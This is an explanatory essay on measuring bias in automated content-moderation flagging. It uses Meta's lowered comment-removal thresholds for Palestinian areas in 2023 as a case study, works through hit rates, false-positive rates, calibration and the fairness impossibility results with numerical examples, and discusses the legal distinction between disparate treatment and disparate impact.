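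Two groups under the same written threshold face different standards if a score at that threshold means a different risk in each group. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, shows that when an algorithm makes the decisions, comparing the outcomes of marginal cases measures this difference in risk, or calibration gap, at the threshold. An outcome test can still find that gap when everyone knows the written rule.

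A check of the scores as a whole can miss it. Suppose 100 of a group's posts score 80% and 60 of them are violations, while 400 posts score 5% and 40 of them are violations. The high-scoring posts contain 20 fewer violations than predicted and the low-scoring posts 20 more. A vendor could truthfully report that the model predicted the right number of violations for the group, even though only 60% of the posts scored at 80% were violations.

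### Four situations behind a gap

Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts with the same mix of risks: 100 posts have a 90% probability of being violations, 100 have a 60% probability and 800 have a 5% probability. The platform's written threshold is 80%, and group A's scores are calibrated, so the platform flags 100 of group A's posts, of which 90 are violations. The table shows group B's results in four situations, assuming reviewers judge violations accurately.

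| What differs for group B | Written threshold | Effective threshold | Posts flagged | Violations among them | Hit rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Separate thresholds | 60% | 60% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Inflated scores | 80% | 60% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Weaker predictions | 80% | 80% | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Biased labels | 80% | 60% | 200 | 150 | 75% |

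**Separate thresholds.** The operator sets a threshold of 60% for group B. The system now removes group B's posts with a 60% risk but leaves up group A's posts with the same risk, and group B's hit rate falls to 75%. The outcome test correctly indicates that group B faces a lower threshold, but anyone who can read the settings already knows this. The test is more useful to outsiders, who may see the hit rates but not the settings.

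Separate written thresholds can also correct for scores that overstate one group's risk. If group B's posts score 80% when their true risk is 60%, the operator could apply one standard to both groups by setting a higher threshold for group B. An auditor who finds two thresholds in the settings still has to work out what true risk each one corresponds to.

**Inflated scores.** The written threshold is 80% for everyone, but the model gives a score of 80% to group B's posts with a 60% risk. The platform flags the same 200 posts as it would under separate thresholds, and the hit rate is again 75%. The effective threshold for group B is 20 points lower, even though no rule mentions group B.

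This can happen even if the model has no information about groups and every label in its training data is correct. Suppose a phrase appears in 800 of group A's training posts, of which 680 are violations, and in 200 of group B's, of which 120 are violations. Since 800 of the 1,000 posts are violations, a model that uses only the phrase gives each post a score of 80%. The true rates are 85% for group A and 60% for group B. The scores are wrong because the model can't distinguish the groups, and they are further off for group B because group A supplied most of the examples.

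With a human decision maker, such as the inspector who overestimated fraud in one group, hit rates can't distinguish inflated estimates from a deliberately lower threshold. With a flagging system, an auditor can check the settings for separate thresholds and compare the logged scores with accurate reviews to see whether one group's scores are too high. The distinction matters because an operator can correct a threshold in a minute but may have to retrain the model to correct inflated scores.

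**Weaker predictions.** The model can't distinguish group B's 100 posts with a 90% risk from 50 of the posts with a 60% risk. It gives all 150 a score of 80%, which is correct on average because 120 of them (90 + 30) are violations. Group B's scores are calibrated, and its effective threshold is 80%, the same as group A's. But its hit rate is still ten points lower than group A's, so the outcome test would wrongly indicate a lower threshold.

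Weaker predictions can also raise a hit rate. Imagine a third group with 100 posts that contain an unmistakable slur, 99 of them violations. A model that could interpret the group's dialect accurately would also flag another 100 posts, each with a 90% risk of being a violation, for an overall hit rate of 94.5%. A model that detects only the slur flags just the first 100 posts and has a hit rate of 99%. The second model misses about 90 violations that the first would catch, yet its higher hit rate might look like evidence of restraint or even favouritism.

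One could object that group B does face a lower threshold here, because a reviewer who understood its posts would see the platform removing some with a 60% risk. That depends on whose knowledge defines the risk. Gaebler and Goel define it by what the decision maker knows, and by that definition group B's threshold is no lower. Similarly, Hull would not consider a judge biased for overlooking part of the evidence if the judge draws accurate conclusions from the rest. This position is reasonable for a judge doing their best, but harder to defend for a company that could buy better predictions for one language and has spent the money on another.

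**Biased labels.** The reviewers who labelled the training data mistook half of group B's innocent posts in the two riskiest bands for violations. Of every 100 group B posts with a true risk of 60%, they labelled 80 as violations, made up of the 60 real violations and 20 of the 40 innocent posts. The model learned to predict these labels accurately, so it gives those posts a risk of 80%. Group B's effective threshold is again 60%.

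If accurate reviewers check the flags, the hit rate is 75%, as with any other inflated score. But if the original reviewers check them, they confirm 95 of the posts with a 90% risk and 80 of those with a 60% risk. The hit rate is then 87.5%, which removes most of the gap with group A. The logged scores don't reveal the error either, because a score of 80% is correct by these reviewers' standards. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) makes the general point that when wrong labels appear throughout an evaluation dataset, the reported accuracy measures how well a model predicts the wrong labels.

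*Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a survey of research, cites evidence of systematic racial bias in datasets of hateful and abusive tweets, where tweets in African American English are more likely to be labeled abusive. It also notes that detection models reinforce this pattern. Because labels can be biased in this way, an auditor needs to know who judged the hits before drawing conclusions from a hit rate.

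### Meta's thresholds in October 2023

Meta set separate thresholds for filtering Instagram comments after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and Newley Purnell, reports that hateful comments from the region surged and managers tightened the automatic filters. According to one manager, the comments kept coming, particularly from Palestinian areas, and the company tightened the filters again "but only there".

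Shtaya (2023) reports in *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* that Meta's systems normally required 80% certainty to remove an inflammatory comment. The company lowered this to 40% for comments from Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. Shtaya is a digital rights campaigner, but the Israeli outlet Ynetnews reports the same steps in *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, its summary of the Journal article. Meta later confirmed to the BBC that it had toughened moderation of Palestinians' comments. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* also quotes an engineer's internal warning that the change might be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users".

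If the scores were calibrated, the system would remove a Palestinian comment with a 30% chance of breaking the rules but leave up an Israeli or Lebanese comment with the same chance. Among comments scoring right at the 25% threshold, it would remove three harmless comments for every violation, compared with one for every four violations at the usual 80% threshold.

Nobody outside Meta knows whether the scores were calibrated, and there is reason to doubt that they were. According to the Journal, the company's tools had trouble with Palestinian Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data to work effectively. If the scores for Palestinian comments were too low, a comment scored at 25% could have had a true risk of 40%, the same standard as elsewhere. If the scores were too high, the true risk at the threshold was below 25%. The BBC's account of an earlier independent review suggests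 they were too high, because the review found that moderators without enough Arabic expertise had treated innocuous phrases as offensive. If moderators like these labelled the training data, the model would have learned the same mistakes.

The common threshold of 40% may also not have applied to Hebrew comments in practice. Shtaya reports that Meta wasn't using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because there was too little data. Lowering a threshold only affects comments that a classifier scores, so unless another filter covered them, hostile Hebrew comments on Instagram faced no automatic threshold.

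Complaints from users are consistent with excessive removals, but they can't be used to calculate a hit rate. Human Rights Watch invited people with any viewpoint to report censorship in October and November 2023, and judged that 1,050 cases were improper suppression of peaceful content. All but one involved support for Palestine. Cristiano (2026), in *The Platformicide of Palestine*, analysed 3,520 cases that users submitted over five years to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group. Meta acknowledged 14 wrongful removals among the cases from before the attack and 248 among those from after it, even though there were fewer cases after the attack. Both organisations warn that their samples aren't representative. Calculating a hit rate requires a sample of everything the system removed, because people rarely complain about removals they accept as correct. Complaints therefore include many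 of the mistakes and few of the hits.

### Whether a crisis justifies a lower threshold

The outcome test's fourth premise is that a mistaken flag does the same harm in every group, and so does a missed violation. This premise is harder to defend in a crisis, because a threat that readers would ignore in a quiet month might get someone killed during a war. If *m* is the harm from a mistaken flag and *v* the harm from a missed violation, the best threshold is *m* / (*m* + *v*). An operator who chooses a threshold *t* is therefore acting as if *v* / *m* equals (1 − *t*) / *t*.

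| Threshold | Implied harm of a missed violation, relative to a mistaken removal |
|---:|---:|
| 80% | 0.25 times |
| 40% | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 3 times |

Meta's first cut implies that missed violations had become six times as serious, relative to mistaken removals, as they were in normal times. That is a large change, but not absurd in the days after a massacre. The further cut implies that missing a hateful comment from the Palestinian territories was twice as serious, relative to a mistaken removal, as missing one from Israel or Lebanon.

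Meta gave a different reason for the second cut. According to Ynetnews, a spokesperson said that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, and that the company lowered the threshold to match the results in other regions. The BBC quotes Meta as citing a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories. Both are claims about the base rate, which isn't in the formula. If more of a region's comments break the rules, a threshold shared by all regions will already remove more comments there.

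Aiming for equal results across regions also penalises harmless users for their neighbours' behaviour. Suppose one region posts 100 comments with a 60% risk of being a violation, 100 with a 30% risk and 800 with a 2% risk. With a threshold of 40%, about 46 violations stay up. A more hostile region posts 200 comments with a 60% risk, 200 with a 30% risk and 600 with a 2% risk, so about 72 violations stay up. Lowering the threshold there to 25% removes about 60 of these, but it also removes about 140 harmless comments that would have stayed up in the other region.

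A better defence of Meta would be that each comment does more harm when there are more like it. One threat in a thread is unpleasant, but hundreds can drive people out or start to look like a campaign. A shortage of reviewers could also matter, if the realistic alternative to automatic removal was no moderation. Either argument might justify some difference between regions, but neither appears in the reported explanation. Meta would also need evidence about harm to show that the right figure was 25% rather than, say, 35%.

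The Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear appeals against its content decisions, considered a different set of lowered thresholds. Its December 2023 decision *Al-Shifa Hospital* examined the automatic removal of violent and graphic content, for which Meta had lowered the threshold after the attack. A companion decision, *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, describes similar reductions for hate speech, incitement and bullying. The Board describes these measures as applying to content from Israel and Gaza alike, in every language, whereas the 25% threshold applied only to comments from the Palestinian territories.

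Meta told the Board that it had put safety first. Lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss violations while it was short of human reviewers, but also led to more mistaken removals. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional restrictions if they are temporary and proportionate, but not that safety justified erring on the side of removing graphic content that people post to condemn or document possible war crimes. Journalists had little access to Gaza, and the Board argued that such removals could also keep safety information from people on the ground.

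The Board's point, in terms of the formula, is that war raises *m* as well as *v*, because a mistaken removal does more harm when the post is one of the few records of an event. If both harms double, the best threshold stays where it was. The balance can also shift within weeks. The Board noted that the situation in Gaza in November no longer presented the same problems as the aftermath of October 7, when attackers were broadcasting their own atrocities, yet Meta had not restored the old thresholds by December 11.

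The hospital video is weaker evidence against lowered thresholds than it first appears. It showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Meta's system removed it under a rule against visible internal organs and rejected the user's appeal because the classifier indicated "a high confidence level" of a violation. No person reviewed the video either time. Meta later conceded that it couldn't tell whether the video showed organs. The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the removal, but if the video's score was very high, the system could have removed it under the old threshold too, and the error would have been in the score.

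### What Meta has changed since

Meta told the BBC in late 2024 that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but didn't say when. Its September 2024 report on its response to the independent review didn't mention the lowered thresholds (Meta, 2024). By then Meta could route Arabic content to suitable systems more accurately, but it hadn't finished building separate routing for different dialects. It had also tested a way of measuring whether its products work differently for people of different races and ethnicities, but was still looking for a method. Better routing could improve predictions for Palestinian Arabic, but Meta would struggle to show the improvement without that measurement.

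The Oversight Board had also asked Meta to explain in plain language how it sets the thresholds for removing content or sending it to a reviewer. Meta marked this recommendation complete in its report for the second half of 2024, after reviewing the relevant pages of its website. In January 2025 it announced a broader shift towards allowing more speech, and it has since used automated enforcement more selectively.

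Meta now also publishes figures on mistaken removals. For the third quarter of 2025, *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta removed less than 1% of all content for breaking its rules, and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that it removed less than 0.1% of all content by mistake. Both percentages use all content as the denominator, so the hit rate can't be calculated from them. If Meta removed 0.9% of content and 0.09% was a mistake, the hit rate was 90%, but if it removed only 0.2% with the same share of mistakes, the hit rate was 55%. Even a known worldwide hit rate would not show whether Palestinian users faced a lower threshold than others.

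### Which situations count as discrimination

Hull defines racial bias as a departure from accurate prediction under a single threshold. Separate thresholds are biased if they produce different effective thresholds, and so are inflated scores. Weaker predictions are not biased if the scores are calibrated. Biased labels count as bias because Hull includes decision makers who accurately predict something other than what they should. The definition does not treat a decision maker as biased for using race as an accurate predictor, though many people would call that discrimination.

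Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, use a broader definition. They ask whether an algorithm treats people differently when their actual behaviour would be the same. Let *T* be 1 if a system flags an item and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y* be 1 if the item is a violation and 0 if it is innocent. Adapted to flagging, their measure is

Δ = E[ E(*T* | *B*, *Y*) − E(*T* | *A*, *Y*) ].

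The inner difference is the gap between the two groups' flag rates, calculated separately for innocent items and for violations. The outer average weights these two gaps by how common innocent items and violations are in the two groups combined.

In the example above, 81% of all posts are innocent and 19% are violations. With inflated scores, the platform flags 6.2% of group B's innocent posts and 1.2% of group A's. It flags 78.9% of group B's violations and 47.4% of group A's. The weighted average of these two gaps, Δ, is 10 points. With weaker predictions for group B, the platform flags 3.7% of that group's innocent posts and 63.2% of its violations, and Δ is 5 points. So a model that predicts less well for group B discriminates against it under this definition but is unbiased under Hull's.

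| Situation | Bias at the threshold, as Hull defines it | Unequal treatment, as Arnold and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Yes, 20 points | Yes, 10 points |
| Inflated scores | Yes, 20 points | Yes, 10 points |
| Weaker predictions | No | Yes, 5 points |
| Biased labels, with accurate review | Yes, 20 points | Yes, 10 points |
| Biased labels, with the original reviewers | None visible | Yes, about 8 points |

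Arnold and colleagues applied their measure to bail decisions in New York City, using 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, leaving out race, ethnicity and gender. They then had it recommend release for 73% of defendants, the same share that judges actually released. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved by extrapolating from the results of judges with high release rates to a judge who released everyone.

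Among defendants who would have behaved the same way, the model recommended release for White defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. The raw gap was 10.4 points, so differences in behaviour explained only about a quarter of it. A simpler model gave a similar result. This measure of behaviour is flawed because it includes new arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the defendant. If officers arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, the true disparity could be larger.

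*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) explains how a model without race as an input can produce such a gap. The paper compares each input between Black and White defendants who would behave the same way. In New York, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than White defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which could reflect harsher policing and prosecution in the past. Any model that adds risk for convictions then gives these Black defendants higher scores on average. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, the total disparity is the sum of each input's gap multiplied by its weight. For a conventional model of this kind, the total was 2.5 points of predicted risk.

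An account's record of past removals could have the same effect in content moderation. If a model counts earlier removals as a sign of risk, accounts that had comments removed under a 25% threshold would still get higher scores after the written threshold went back up and was the same for everyone again.

### Different treatment and unequal effects

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. British and EU law make a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Where these laws apply, separate thresholds for racial groups would be disparate treatment, even if the statistics behind them were accurate. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) classifies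 both taste-based and statistical discrimination as disparate treatment. Someone harmed by inflated scores, weaker predictions or biased labels in a model that ignores race would usually have to argue disparate impact. Federal help with such claims has been harder to get since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive its funding. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and states can enforce their own laws. The law also complicates attempts to correct a disparity. Arnold and colleagues remove the disparity from their bail model by adjusting the inputs according to race, and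 they warn that this could replace liability for disparate impact with liability for disparate treatment. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a developer who compares several finished models and picks the one with the smallest racial disparity faces less legal risk, because no decision about an individual then depends on that person's race.

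## Equal hit rates and equal error rates

The outcome test compares how often flags are right, while Arnold and colleagues' measure for bail compares how a model treats people who behave alike. The two can give opposite results for the same system.

A moderator handling an appeal needs the hit rate, while a user who has broken no rule cares about the false-positive rate. Even specialists confuse the two rates. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness* at one point defines the false-positive rate as the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number flagged, which is one minus the hit rate.

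### One model, two kinds of equality

Groups A and B each write 1,000 posts. Group A's posts include 200 violations, and group B's include 50. The model flags 80% of the violations in each group, a share we can call the catch rate (recall, in machine learning). The table shows two ways the model might treat group B's non-violating posts.

| | Violations flagged | Innocent posts flagged | False-positive rate | Hit rate |
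|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A, in both cases | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 5% | 80% |
| Group B, with equal error rates | 40 of 50 | 47.5 of 950 | 5% | 46% |
| Group B, with equal hit rates | 40 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 1.1% | 80% |

With equal error rates, an innocent post from either group has a 5% chance of being flagged, but more than half of group B's flags are mistakes, compared with a fifth of group A's. Equalizing hit rates makes a flag equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent post from group A is then nearly five times as likely to be flagged as one from group B.

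Raising group B's threshold would spare some innocent posts but would normally also let some violations through. To flag 10 innocent posts instead of 47.5 and still catch 40 violations, the model has to get better at distinguishing group B's violations from its innocent posts.

### How the rates constrain each other

Let a group have *N* items, with base rate *p*, catch rate *c* and hit rate *H*. The system flags *Npc* violations. These make up a share *H* of all flags, so there are *Npc* / *H* flags in total, and the number of mistaken ones is

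*Npc* / *H* − *Npc* = *Npc* × (1 − *H*) / *H*.

Dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) innocent items gives the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *H*) / *H* × *c*.

The false positive rate for group A is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. For group B, with the same hit rate, it is 0.053 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 1.1%. The formula is arithmetic, so it holds for any decision-maker, including a police officer.

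Rearranging it shows why equal error rates produce unequal hit rates:

*H* / (1 − *H*) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *c* / false-positive rate.

The left side is the odds that a flagged post is a violation, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds that a post is a violation before the model classifies it. With a catch rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a flag multiplies the odds by 16 in both groups. The odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1 in Group A and from 1:19 to 16:19, slightly worse than even, in Group B.

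### The impossibility results

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to explain a dispute about the COMPAS reoffending scores. The news site ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both races. Both findings were correct. In Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data were recorded as reoffending within two years. With equal hit rates and equal catch rates, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders, which widened the gap.

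If base rates differ and hit rates are equal, the false-positive rates and catch rates can't both be equal, unless the system flags no innocent items or catches nothing. A designer therefore has to give up one of the three equalities. Chouldechova shows that equalising COMPAS's false-positive rates while holding the hit rate at 59% would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. In the example above, the platform could lower group A's false-positive rate to group B's 1.1% and keep its hit rate at 80%, but it would then catch only about 34 of group A's 200 violations instead of 160. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the hit rates differ.

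Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, violations have the same average score in each group, and so do innocent items. No score can meet all three unless the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly.

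A short argument shows why. Let *x* be the average score of a group's violations and *y* the average score of its innocent items. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, and therefore

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be too. The exception is a perfect model, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so the right-hand side is undefined. Even a score that only nearly meets all three conditions needs nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

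*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to two groups, with base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. At a common threshold of 50%, the hit rates are 73.1% for A and 68.5% for B, and the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Although both groups face the same threshold, an auditor comparing hit rates would wrongly suspect a lower one for group B, and an auditor comparing false-positive rates would wrongly suspect a lower one for group A.

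Base rates can change if people respond to how a system treats them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who weigh the burden of obeying a rule against what they gain from a favourable classification. If obeying is generally more burdensome for one group, the designer can equalise both hit rates and error rates only by raising the stakes for that group. Otherwise, some classification rule equalises both with the same stakes for everyone, though it may weaken the incentive to obey. A benefits office could hardly announce different penalties for different ethnic groups, so setting different stakes is of limited use in practice.

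### An identity for the size of the conflict

The impossibility results don't show how large the conflict is. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply an equation for that:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share.

They call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. The equation holds for yes-or-no outcomes when the scores are calibrated overall, even if they aren't calibrated for each group.

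**Mean squared error** measures inaccuracy. It is the average, over all items, of the squared gap between an item's score and its outcome, with a violation counted as 1 and an innocent item as 0. A score of 70% gives a squared gap of 0.09 if the item is a violation and 0.49 if it is innocent.

The **difference in group share** is group A's share of all violations minus its share of all innocent items. In the example, group A wrote 200 of the 250 violations (80%) and 800 of the 1,750 innocent posts (46%), so the difference is about 34 points. It would be zero if the groups had equal base rates.

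**Imbalance** is how much higher group A's scores are than group B's among innocent items, plus the same gap among violations. **Miscalibration** is how much more often group A's items turn out to be violations than group B's items with the same score. Each gap is weighted by the share of all items it covers multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is group A's share of those items. A gap therefore counts most when it covers many items and the groups are evenly mixed.

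If group A has the higher base rate, the total is positive, so an inaccurate model must have at least one positive term on the left. Positive imbalance burdens group A, whose innocent users get higher scores than group B's. Positive miscalibration burdens group B, because the scores overstate its risk compared with group A's.

For a system that only flags or doesn't flag, Elzayn and Goldin score every flagged item at the overall hit rate and every unflagged item at the overall share of violations among unflagged items. For the two cases in the example, the equation gives these figures, with small rounding differences.

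| | Equal error rates | Equal hit rates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean squared error | 0.0547 | 0.0443 |
| Difference in group share | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| Total unfairness | 0.0188 | 0.0152 |
| From unequal hit rates | 0.0104 | 0 |
| From unequal risk among unflagged posts | 0.0083 | 0.0086 |
| From unequal false-positive rates | 0 | 0.0066 |

The total is lower with equal hit rates only because the model then makes 37.5 fewer mistakes. Even with equal hit rates, 5% of group A's unflagged posts are violations, compared with 1% of group B's, so they don't remove all the miscalibration.

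Total unfairness falls as a model becomes more accurate. Elzayn and Goldin found this when they trained four kinds of model on four standard datasets, including the COMPAS data, and gave them progressively more information about each person. They also tried existing methods for making models fairer. Those that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and they often made the model less accurate, which increased the total.

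However, a smaller total doesn't guarantee that every gap shrinks. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that as a learned score approaches the best possible score, it can violate equal error rates more strongly. This is compatible with the identity because training removes miscalibration, so imbalance has to account for whatever total remains. The terms are also signed, so a large gap in one direction can cancel a large gap in the other, and a total near zero doesn't prove that either group is well treated.

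### The case for equal hit rates

Defenders of equal hit rates base their case on the fact that whoever acts on a flag doesn't know which people are innocent. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that equal predictive values (the hit rate and its counterpart for unflagged cases) are the only formal test of procedural fairness. Hinsch imagines an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. The passenger can treat the false-positive rate as his own risk of a false alarm, but the security staff can't, because they don't know he is innocent. Hinsch thinks it would be indefensible to require the staff always to act on what passengers know about themselves.

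He adds that if base rates differ and predictive values are equal, error rates must differ, so unequal error rates alone are not evidence of an unfair procedure. He also worries that if regulators accept both standards, developers will pick whichever suits their commercial interests.

The airport argument works for the decision about one passenger but is less convincing for the design of the whole system. Staff can't tell which bearded man is harmless, but the airport can estimate what share of harmless bearded men it stops and decide whether that is acceptable. Hinsch thinks unequal error rates matter, but as a question of distributive justice (how a society shares out burdens) rather than procedural fairness.

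Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that equal false-positive rates are not a measure of fairness at all. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show what enforcing them would involve in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. Suppose the best policy is to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of such an offence. The least harmful way to equalise false-positive rates would then be to detain White defendants at a risk of 17% or more and Black defendants at 31% or more, which is the kind of double standard the outcome test is meant to detect.

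They also show that false-positive rates can fall for bad reasons. When they made the predictions for Black defendants steadily worse, the two races' false-positive rates became equal only once the model was barely better than guessing. Using that model would mean detaining fewer innocent Black defendants, but choosing which Black defendants to detain almost at random.

Neither objection supports equal hit rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel reject both standards because of infra-marginality, and Hedden (2021) gives an example of why in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. People receive coins, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then go at random into one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

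| | Coins | Hit rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Room A | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 75% | 30% |
| Room B | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% | 60% | 40% |

Half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The predictor ignores the rooms and makes the best possible use of the labels, yet its hit rates and error rates differ between the rooms. Hedden concludes that neither equality is necessary for fairness, though a violation may still be evidence of something unfair. He considers eleven criteria, and the example shows that all except calibration within groups are unnecessary for fairness.

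### The case for equal error rates

The example of the rooms leaves out history, which defenders of equal error rates think matters. *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a problem that the philosopher Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. People in disadvantaged groups often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, such as an address in a prosperous area, so those who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble find it harder to show this. If a group's base rate is high, its innocent members are more likely to be wrongly flagged because they resemble the guilty ones.

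That harm can be large. Chouldechova shows that if everyone rated high-risk gets the same extension to their sentence, the average extra time served by people who would not have reoffended differs between groups by the length of the extension multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. If a platform suspended an account for seven days after every flag, each innocent post in the example would lead to an average suspension of 0.35 days in group A and 0.07 in group B. The gap in the COMPAS data remained after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

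*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* challenges the priority of calibration. It argues that we don't assume an uncalibrated judgment in ordinary hiring is unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Correcting a model after training to reduce the gap in false-positive rates between groups could therefore be legitimate.

More modestly, *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to suspect unfairness but not as proof. The difference might mean that an operator cares less about mistakes against one group. In the example with equal error rates, the model makes one mistaken flag for each missed violation in group A and nearly five in group B. Different base rates explain that gap, so the ratio alone can't establish that the model is unfair.

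How much a false positive matters also depends on its consequences. *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that more false positives for Black inmates seem unfair if the result is prison, but not if it is access to helpful services. A system that automatically deletes flagged posts is closer to the prison case. A high false-positive rate is much less of a threat to innocent users if a person checks every flag before anything happens to the user.

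### Which complaints need which figures

A hit-rate gap is enough to support the complaint that flags against one group are wrong more often. Because just 46% of flags against group B are correct, its users can fairly say that someone should review their flagged posts before the platform removes them. They don't need to prove anything about thresholds or motives.

A gap in hit rates or false-positive rates suggests, but does not prove, that the system flags a group on weaker evidence. In the risk distributions that Corbett-Davies and Goel examine, a higher base rate raises both the hit rate and the false-positive rate when the threshold stays the same. A low hit rate may therefore reflect a low threshold or a low base rate, and a high false-positive rate may reflect a low threshold or a high base rate. The evidence of a low threshold is stronger when a group has both a low hit rate and a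 high false-positive rate, because a difference in base rates would usually move both rates in the same direction. Less accurate predictions for that group could still produce the pattern.

To answer innocent users who say they are at greater risk of being flagged, an operator needs false-positive rates, not equal hit rates. Calculating these rates exactly requires a review of unflagged items, but approximating them often doesn't. The flag rate multiplied by (1 − *H*) is the number of mistaken flags per item, and dividing that by (1 − *p*) gives the false-positive rate. If only 2% of a group's posts break the rules, leaving out the division makes the estimate just 2% lower than the true rate. For this estimate, an auditor needs only the hit rate, the number of flags and the total number of posts from each group. This shortcut doesn't work for the complaint that a system lets another group's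 violations through, because all the missed violations are among the unflagged items.

A false-positive rate per post can also mislead. If group A's users added 800 holiday photos that the system never flagged, their false-positive rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, although the system would still wrongly remove the same 40 posts and the hit rate would stay at 80%. To measure the risk to people, an auditor should count how many users who broke no rules had a post flagged over, say, a month. Counting people instead of cases makes less difference for benefit claims, because most people have only one claim at a time.

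## Tests that look for the threshold itself

Groups can have equal hit rates or equal error rates even when they face different thresholds, so an auditor who suspects a double standard has to estimate the thresholds themselves. Economists and statisticians have proposed several methods. Most were designed to study police officers and judges, who keep no record of how suspicious they were, so these methods rely on extra assumptions or on comparisons between decision makers. An auditor who can see a model's scores can more simply review items close to the threshold.

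### Comparing officers of different races

Anwar and Fang compare groups of officers instead of groups of drivers. White and Black troopers who patrol the same roads stop much the same mix of White drivers. If White troopers search those drivers more often than Black troopers do, the difference can't come from the drivers, so White troopers must have a lower threshold for searching them.

A trooper without prejudice applies the same threshold to every driver. So if White troopers are more willing than Black troopers to search White drivers, they should also be more willing to search Black drivers. Suppose White troopers search 5% of White drivers and 9% of Black drivers, while Black troopers search 6% of White drivers and 7% of Black drivers. White troopers then have the higher threshold for White drivers and the lower one for Black drivers, so at least one group of troopers must be applying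 different thresholds to White and Black drivers. Whichever troopers search a group of drivers more often should have the lower hit rate for that group, because a lower threshold leads them to search drivers who are less likely to be carrying contraband.

The test can't identify which troopers are prejudiced. Simoiu and colleagues point out that it also detects no prejudice if officers of every race are equally harsh towards Black drivers, because the order never changes. In the Florida records, Anwar and Fang could reject the hypothesis that troopers of all races search alike, but not that they were equally prejudiced or unprejudiced.

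The test compares several decision-makers, but a flagging model is only one. Running the same scores at two thresholds wouldn't help, because the lower threshold flags more items from every group. An auditor could run two vendors' models on the same posts, but the models would pick up different signals, so their risk distributions would differ. The test is better suited to the people who review flagged items, provided the operator assigns them cases at random and knows which group each reviewer belongs to.

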